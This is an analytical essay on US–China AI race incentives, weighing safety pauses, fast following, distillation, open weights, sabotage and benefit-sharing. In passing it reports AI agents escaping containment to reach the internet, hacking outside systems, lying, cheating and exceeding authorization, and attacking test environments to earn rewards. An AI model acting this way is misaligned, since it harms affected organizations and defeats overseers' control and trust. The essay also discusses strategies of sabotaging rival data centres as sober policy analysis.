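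OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026), although in February it had weakened its commitment to pause (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

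OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. A developer that skipped such pauses could save more time than the leader in Gan's scenario would save by giving up all its safety compute for the whole race. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But a two-week pause may set research back by less than two weeks, because the developer can use the chips for something else. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the compute it allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the compute for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total compute in those workloads fell by only about 2%. Research could have slowed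 by more than that, because the other projects may have been less valuable. A laggard short of chips would probably have many other uses for them too, so pausing work on one dangerous model would set it back less.

The cancelled release also delayed OpenAI less than it might seem. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model sometime in October. GPT-6.2 therefore arrived two and a half to seven weeks after the planned launch. If GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1 would have been, the loss was smaller still.

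A laggard may also have fewer safety pauses to skip. OpenAI slowed down because its models could break into well-protected systems. A developer whose models cannot yet do this has less reason to pause, and it catches up whenever the leader does. It would face the same decision once its own models could break into such systems.

The value of the saved time depends on how far behind the laggard is. Suppose that skipping every test and pause would raise a distant laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 7% but add a 10% risk of a shared disaster. By the earlier condition for a worthwhile gamble, it should do this only if it considers defeat more than 0.83 times as bad as the disaster. If it were close behind and the same shortcuts raised its chance from 20% to 35%, the threshold would be 0.40. A laggard that chip controls had left far behind would therefore have less reason to take these shortcuts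 than one that had almost caught up.

### What an unreliable system costs

Shortcuts can also slow a developer down. OpenAI's pauses followed failures to contain its own agents, so better security might have prevented some of the delay. A laggard that ignored such failures could keep training, but its agents might damage the systems it needed for research. Outsiders would also notice some of the incidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

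Unreliable models are less useful even if they cause no accident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A company or an army that used such a model would have to check its work. Checking is already a large burden in AI research, where people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

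Some safety work should therefore also improve performance. One example is training a model not to "reward hack", or earn rewards without doing what its developers wanted. A model that cheats on a programming task is both harder to trust and worse at programming. OpenAI tested this behaviour by giving models very difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of one set of tests. OpenAI says its newer model, Astra, never tried, although it was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This shows that a model can become more capable and better behaved at the same time, but not that the safety training made Astra more capable. OpenAI was also about to sell Astra when it reported these results.

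Safety work may benefit a laggard less than a leader. The essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules could help the United States keep its lead, because the security that stops an AI system from escaping also stops Chinese spies from stealing it. A laggard has fewer secrets worth stealing.

Other precautions deliberately make a model less useful for some purposes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A government that wanted to attack a rival's networks could leave these restrictions out of its own version of a model. This would require hardly any extra chips. It would not bring a better model any sooner, but it would let the government use its existing model in ways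 a cautious developer would not allow.

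## What else a laggard can do: follow, publish weights, or sabotage

The argument's fourth premise is that no safer option would serve a laggard as well as a gamble. But a laggard can also copy the leader, publish its own models for anyone to use, or sabotage the leader's programme. Copying is the safest of these, and for a developer short of chips it probably saves far more time than cutting safety work.

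### Copying the leader

A fast follower lets others reach a capability first and then reproduces it at lower cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether this could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, which is roughly the position of several Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A follower can rebuild what the leader has shown to be possible. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it from limited public information. But a follower still has to work out which details matter, then train its own model for perhaps three months while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed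 their need to do research. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Epoch gives results for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 83.9% on the mathematics test and 33.8% on the science questions.

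Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not ten times. If it tripled the effective compute of a laggard that had a tenth of the leader's, the laggard would need 25.4 months instead of 33.1 in the earlier extension of Gan's formula. Moving all its safety compute to research would save less than one month. This comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because nobody can train on the outputs of a model that the leader has not yet built. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a similar estimate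 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a 13-month lead without distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

Stealing the leader's weights would be even quicker, since the laggard would get a finished model without training it. The laggard would still need chips to run the model, and it could not learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. If the leader discovered the theft, it could respond with sanctions and better security.

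*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and foreign releases as separate routes to the same capability. If each succeeds at a constant rate, the rates add. With three independent routes that would each take two years on average, the expected wait for the first success is eight months. Closing one route raises the wait to a year, and closing a second raises it to two years, so the second closure adds three times as much delay as the first.

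A follower that copies the leader's methods shares many of the leader's successes and failures, so copying is not a high-variance bet. A follower that wants to overtake the leader can gamble on research instead. Epoch notes that a shortage of compute pushes companies towards risky algorithmic "moonshots" that would greatly reduce the compute they need. A failed moonshot wastes chips and time, but it need not endanger anyone.

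### How far behind the followers are

Followers have stayed fairly close. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient standard. Epoch treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch says the true gap may also be larger because leading companies do not always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on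 LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside services that host open models sometimes run them less well.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025.

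AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. Its results cover only hacking, and they do not show whether followers can match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. By October the gap on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page was six to seven months.

| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
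| Open and closed models, January–May 2026, general ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, mid-2026, hacking | 4–7 |
| Open and closed models, October 2026, hacking | 6–7 |

Other evaluations of particular models differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, an American analyst declared that China had caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at only about 3%.

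Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on everyday programming and office tasks, but not on difficult hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below them on the hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that when asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. They also report that it completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

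The estimated gap also depends on whether it is measured back from the laggard's model or forward from the leader's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post on a personal blog, scaling01 (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 matched what American models could do 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But scaling01 expects the fastest-improving Chinese developers to need more than eight months from the launch of Mythos Preview to match it. A laggard deciding whether to gamble should care more about the second figure, though it is less certain because it is a forecast.

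### If leaders withhold their best models

Fast following depends partly on the leader selling access to its models. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

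A developer can also keep a model to itself. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, Anthropic could use the model for research and outsiders could not train on its outputs. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

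By November 2026, following seemed to be getting harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases as a result. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. The article suggests that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine, though this is a trade-press forecast.

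If a model is withheld, rivals will still learn that its capabilities are possible, which helped them reproduce OpenAI's o1, but they will have to do more of the research themselves. They may also have little reason to expect the restrictions to ease. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her the United States needed to be further ahead before it could slow down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far would be enough.

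### Publishing the weights

Many Chinese developers publish the parameters, or weights, of their best models, which attracts customers who want a cheap model they can adapt and run on their own computers. In July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking exaggerates their share of the whole market because most users of American models such as Claude do not go through OpenRouter.

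Publishing weights also saves the developer compute, because users run the model on their own chips or pay another company to run it. This helps developers that would otherwise use most of their chips to serve customers.

It could also reduce the leader's profits. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which several models built the same website for a fictional coffee shop. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3, and most of the sites worked fully. Polsia, an American start-up, cut its AI costs from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model.

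If such competition forced leaders to cut prices, they would have less money for chips. There is little sign of this so far. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August. Leaders can also sell cheaper models of their own, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which built the coffee shop's website for $4.35.

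Widespread use might let a laggard influence technical standards, as other companies build tools and products around its models. But customers who chose those models for their price may switch if prices change. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

The laggard gives up revenue in return. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, although openness is only one reason. The leader can also download a published model and copy its best ideas. Perhaps for these reasons, Chinese companies have followed different policies. Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed.

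American policy can raise or lower demand for open models. According to El Financiero, the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, which would cost their developers American customers. But the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gave other countries a reason to want models that no foreign government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance.

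### The dangers of open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Users can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, though they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past these refusals with a few repeated attempts.

Open models can already do some damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The fixes were public, so the model could work out which flaws they repaired. It produced attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

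Defenders also benefit from published weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Commey's model, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who already has access. Under its baseline assumptions, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute for a restricted model within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights immediately therefore raises the attacker's chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. But a casual attacker with no other source goes from no access to full access, and may cause enough harm to outweigh the defenders' gains.

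Publishing a model's weights is an ordinary commercial decision when its abilities are modest, but it would be a gamble with other people's safety if the model could help people cause a catastrophe. The laggard would gain users, while much of the damage might fall on other countries. But publishing the weights would be unlikely to win the race, because the leader could use the model too.

### Attacking the leader's programme

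A laggard can also slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, when neither side could start a nuclear war and expect to survive.

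A state could start by spying on a rival's project and then secretly corrupt the project's training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power stations that supply the data centres, or finally bomb the data centres. Governments that expected this response would see little to gain from a bid for dominance, and a laggard would have less reason to rush. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

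Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this kind of sabotage requires a state to strike before its rival has done it any harm.

It may also be hard to tell when to strike. Satellites can photograph a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Even a successful attack might only delay the leader, which would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme in secret.

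Sabotage becomes more dangerous when it has to be repeated. Suppose each operation delays the leader by six months and has a 5% chance of starting a war. A two-year delay takes four operations, with a combined risk of about 19%. If the campaign otherwise prevented defeat, and a war were as bad as a shared disaster, the laggard should try it whenever it considered defeat more than 0.19 times as bad as the war. The threshold was 0.33 for the reckless development programme described earlier, which had a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. A laggard that refused to risk an AI accident by cutting corners in its own laboratories might therefore still risk a war through sabotage. Bombing would be harder to justify, with a threshold of 0.5 if it were as likely to start a war as to succeed.

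These figures leave out retaliation in kind. A leader that suffered a cyberattack could sabotage the laggard's data centres in return, and the laggard has fewer chips to lose. The leader could also mistake espionage for the start of an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers were stealing information, but a government that finds intruders in its data centres may not know whether they plan to steal a model or destroy it.

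Another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines when a state might use force to stop a rival's progress. An attack makes sense only if leaders expect the rival's AI to leave them in an intolerable position, believe that force would delay it substantially, and think they could withstand the resulting conflict. The third condition is especially hard to meet against a nuclear power. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided against it. A laggard might still strike if it expected to lose the chance later, as Japan did in 1941.

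### When following is enough

Whether a laggard can settle for following depends on how long it has to wait compared with how long a new capability stays valuable. Suppose the leader gets all the benefits of a capability until the laggard copies it, and then the two share them equally. If the lag is a fraction x of the capability's useful life, the leader gets (1 + x)/2 of the total benefits and the follower gets (1 − x)/2, a difference of x.

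The laggard could instead take the gamble with a 20% chance of coming first and a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose that a disaster would destroy its share of the benefits, along with existing wealth equal to the capability's total benefits. The laggard should gamble only if

0.2x > 0.1 × (1 + (1 − x)/2),

which means that x must be above 0.6. With a lag of six months, it should follow unless the capability loses its value within ten months. With a lag of nine months, it should follow unless the capability loses its value within 15.

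Many uses of AI, such as designing medicines or automating factories, should stay valuable for longer than the lag. The case for following is therefore fairly strong while lags are short and the leader cannot use its lead to shut others out.

Following works less well if AI speeds up its own development, because the same lag in months then becomes a larger gap in capability. If AI capability doubled every three months instead of every year, a leader six months ahead would be four times as capable as the laggard instead of 1.4 times. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, sees an early form of this, writing that China is fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now".

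Following also fails if the leader can win by using its technology once, for example to disable the laggard's armed forces before the laggard can copy the technology. Second place is then worth nothing, so x is effectively 1 and the gamble is worth taking. Even without a decisive weapon, restrictions on chips and distillation could push a laggard towards gambling or sabotage, because they lengthen the lag and so raise x.

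## Benefit-sharing and reassurance for the losing state

A leader can also give the laggard less reason to gamble by making second place worth more. Part of the argument's fifth premise is that nobody would compensate a laggard for holding back. Benefit-sharing would provide that compensation by guaranteeing the loser part of what the winner gains. The main difficulty is that a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, and the laggard knows this in advance.

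### How large the share would have to be

Suppose the guarantee makes up a fraction s of the difference between winning and losing. The cost of losing then falls from e to e(1 − s), so the laggard gambles only if

e(1 − s) > d/(w + d).

For the gamble with a 20% chance of winning (w) and a 10% chance of disaster (d), the right-hand side is 0.33. If e is 0.6, the share has to exceed about 44% to remove the incentive to gamble. The 44% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured e for a real government.

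The calculation assumes that the laggard keeps its share even if it gambles and fails. If gambling forfeits the share, the laggard should hold back whenever s is above

(w + d) − d/e,

which is only 13% in this example.

| Cost of losing (e) | Share needed if the laggard keeps it regardless | Share needed if gambling forfeits it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 19% |

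A conditional share of the benefits, which the losing state forfeits if it gambles, works like an offer of exile that expires if a leader fights on. But the leading state has to notice the gamble. If it noticed only half the time, the share would have to be about 21% instead of 13% to deter the losing state.

The leader also has to find the deal worthwhile. If its cost of losing is also 0.6, its expected loss from the laggard's gamble is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.22. If everything the laggard receives comes out of the leader's gains, the leader gives up 0.27 under the 44% guarantee and 0.08 under the conditional 13% share, so only the conditional offer leaves it better off than facing the gamble.

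A leading state may give up little by sharing AI. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) points out that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it. The paper compares AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the largest prey only by cooperating. The argument applies better to medicine and manufacturing than to military power, which is worth less to a state when its rival also has it.

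### What the leader could offer

Access to finished models is the easiest benefit to share. The leading state can let the losing state use a model over the internet without revealing how the model works. The leading state can also cut off that access within hours, which makes access a good conditional reward but a poor long-term guarantee.

Chips are harder to take back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The agency would also promote AI access and benefit-sharing. By developing AI under supervision, a lagging state could then get some of the compute that export controls deny it.

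The leader could also share revenue, but money would do little to reassure a government whose main fear is domination. That government might care more about a security guarantee, such as a promise not to use AI against its nuclear forces. Such guarantees have a mixed record. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from several countries, including Russia, which invaded it in 2014.

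Stafford and Trager, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop weapons technology from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons, some of them capable of building a bomb, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The superpowers then accepted articles that protected civilian nuclear programmes and committed members to sharing equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

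Not everyone reads the treaty as a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had not committed itself to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Alliances also discouraged some countries from building nuclear weapons.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, aims to prevent either side from winning outright. It calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research, according to Semafor, and to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Data centres that train the most advanced models would have to publish their methods, while those serving customers could keep their work private (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).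 The trailing state would therefore learn much of what the leader knew. According to the commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, one of the plan's aims is to prevent any laboratory or nation from having exclusive control of superintelligence.

### Whether the winner would keep its promise

Suppose a leader pays its rival every year to stay out of the race, and by the fifth year its lead will be too large for the rival to close. The leader has no reason to pay in the fifth year. The rival can foresee this, so it would rather resume racing in the fourth year, while it still has a chance. But then the leader has no reason to pay in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Stafford and Trager find that deals based on money can unravel in this way, especially when technology advances quickly. If the leader instead makes a single payment in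 advance, the rival can take the money and keep racing.

Their alternative is for the leader to share technology. In their model, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard could resume racing if the leader broke the agreement. The leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

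Whether a sharing agreement works depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides keep the agreement only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in the same example, the leader refuses to share however far behind the laggard is, because it has less to fear from a race.

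In the model, the leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, and the laggard suffers the harm of losing from then on, so the model does not show that a winner would share its victory. The laggard agrees to the deal because it expects to receive useful technology for a long time first. In the example, each discovery has only a 10% chance of being the final one. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would have much less to gain from such a deal.

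The problem is worse if the winner might gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the laggard sees an even chance of this and considers it as bad as a disaster, a loss of 1. If it otherwise expects a loss of only 0.2, its average loss is still 0.6. If the winner would keep its promise only in the milder case, even a promise to share everything would lower that average to 0.5 at best, and the laggard would still gamble. A share that the laggard would forfeit by gambling could work, but it would have to be at least 80% in the milder case.

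Early transfers partly solve this, because the laggard does not have to trust the winner to deliver them later. They also give the laggard more to lose in a disaster, much as extra capital does for a bank's owners. But the leader cannot threaten to withhold what it has already handed over, so these transfers have to meet the higher requirement in the first table.

Verification could show each side whether the other is racing in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Members would keep access to current, safe AI applications. Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), which would leave 150,000 of every 10 million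 untracked. According to the same summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

Perfect monitoring may not be necessary, since Stafford and Trager find that some technology-sharing deals survive even when one side cannot observe the other's research at all. However, if a winner stops sharing, inspectors can only report it, not make the winner resume.

The leader could also put some of the benefits beyond its own reach, for example by building data centres in the laggard's territory or a neutral country before the race ends. The winner would find these hard to take back if it were merely richer, but it might seize or destroy them if it could disable the laggard's armed forces.

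Deterrence is the remaining way to enforce a promise to share the gains. A losing state that kept a working nuclear force, or could credibly threaten to sabotage the leader's data centres, could do serious harm to a leader that broke its promise. But such a state also has less reason to fear second place, so the promise is most credible when the losing state needs it least. This is a reason to prefer Plan A, which tries to prevent a decisive victory, to any plan for sharing the gains afterwards.

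### Paying a rival to hold back

Rewards can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. If a leader shares benefits only with rivals close enough to threaten it, a state that is far behind has a reason to catch up before bargaining. Other countries might start AI programmes for the same reason.

The evidence from sharing nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. The state leading the AI race could similarly share benefits only in return for restraint it could verify, and withdraw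 them in stages, much as American regulators restrict a bank in stages as it weakens.

Some shared benefits could also make the laggard's gamble more likely to succeed. If extra chips raised its chance of success from 20% to 30%, the threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.25, and the unconditional share needed would rise from 44% to 58%. Medicines or access to a supervised model would be safer to share than chips the laggard could use as it liked.

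American leaders have shown little interest in sharing AI's benefits with China. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described keeping that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

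### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Sharing safety methods with a laggard could benefit both sides by reducing accidents. But a laggard that considers its technology too dangerous to use may start using it once it is slightly safer. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In the low-enmity example, the harm from losing is 0.3, and the laggard's technology ends the race half the time it is used, through either victory or disaster. Under the earlier gambling condition, a laggard otherwise sure to lose would deploy at any disaster risk below 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. In the full model, the laggard abstains only when the risk per full deployment (each use of the most powerful version a state can build) exceeds about 17%. Above about 20%, the leader also waits.

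The table uses the model and the same figures to calculate the overall chance of disaster when one state starts a level behind.

| Disaster risk per full deployment | Overall risk if the cost of losing is 0.3 | Overall risk if the cost of losing is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 8% | 9% | 9% |

If the cost of losing is 0.3, a safety method that cut the risk per deployment from 18% to 16% would nearly double the overall risk, because the laggard would start deploying and the leader would switch from a weaker, safer version to its most powerful one. The method would have to cut the risk per deployment below about 9% to make the race safer than it was at 18%.

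When the cost of losing is 0.6, every improvement in the table helps, because both states are already deploying the most powerful versions they can build. Sharing safety methods is therefore more likely to help when rivals greatly fear losing, although Stafford and colleagues find that it can still backfire if the technology is even more dangerous.

The two kinds of reassurance can also interfere with each other. If each deployment carries an 18% risk, a benefit-sharing deal that lowered the harm of losing from 0.6 to 0.3 would halve the overall risk. If safety improvements had already cut the risk per deployment to 16%, the same deal would achieve nothing, because the laggard would deploy either way. A leader that offered the deal along with a small safety improvement could therefore lose most of the deal's reduction in overall risk.

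Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the danger, or to work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret.

### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the dangers they share from AI, but not how to share the gains. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides announced another round in November and a channel for communicating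 about AI incidents.

The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the relationship might not support much more than the September results. He added that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

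On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Sharing tests is less likely to cause risk compensation than sharing methods that make a model slightly safer, because a test that exposes a serious flaw gives a government a reason to wait.

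Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough.

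Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This would rule out one kind of gamble, in which the losing state rushes to hand military decisions to AI. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can easily see whether a person or a program approved the other's attack. Bessent also said that the H200 would remain the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled.

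The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways to verify limits on AI development. A conditional share of AI's benefits would need similar checks, since the leader would have to know when the laggard broke the deal.
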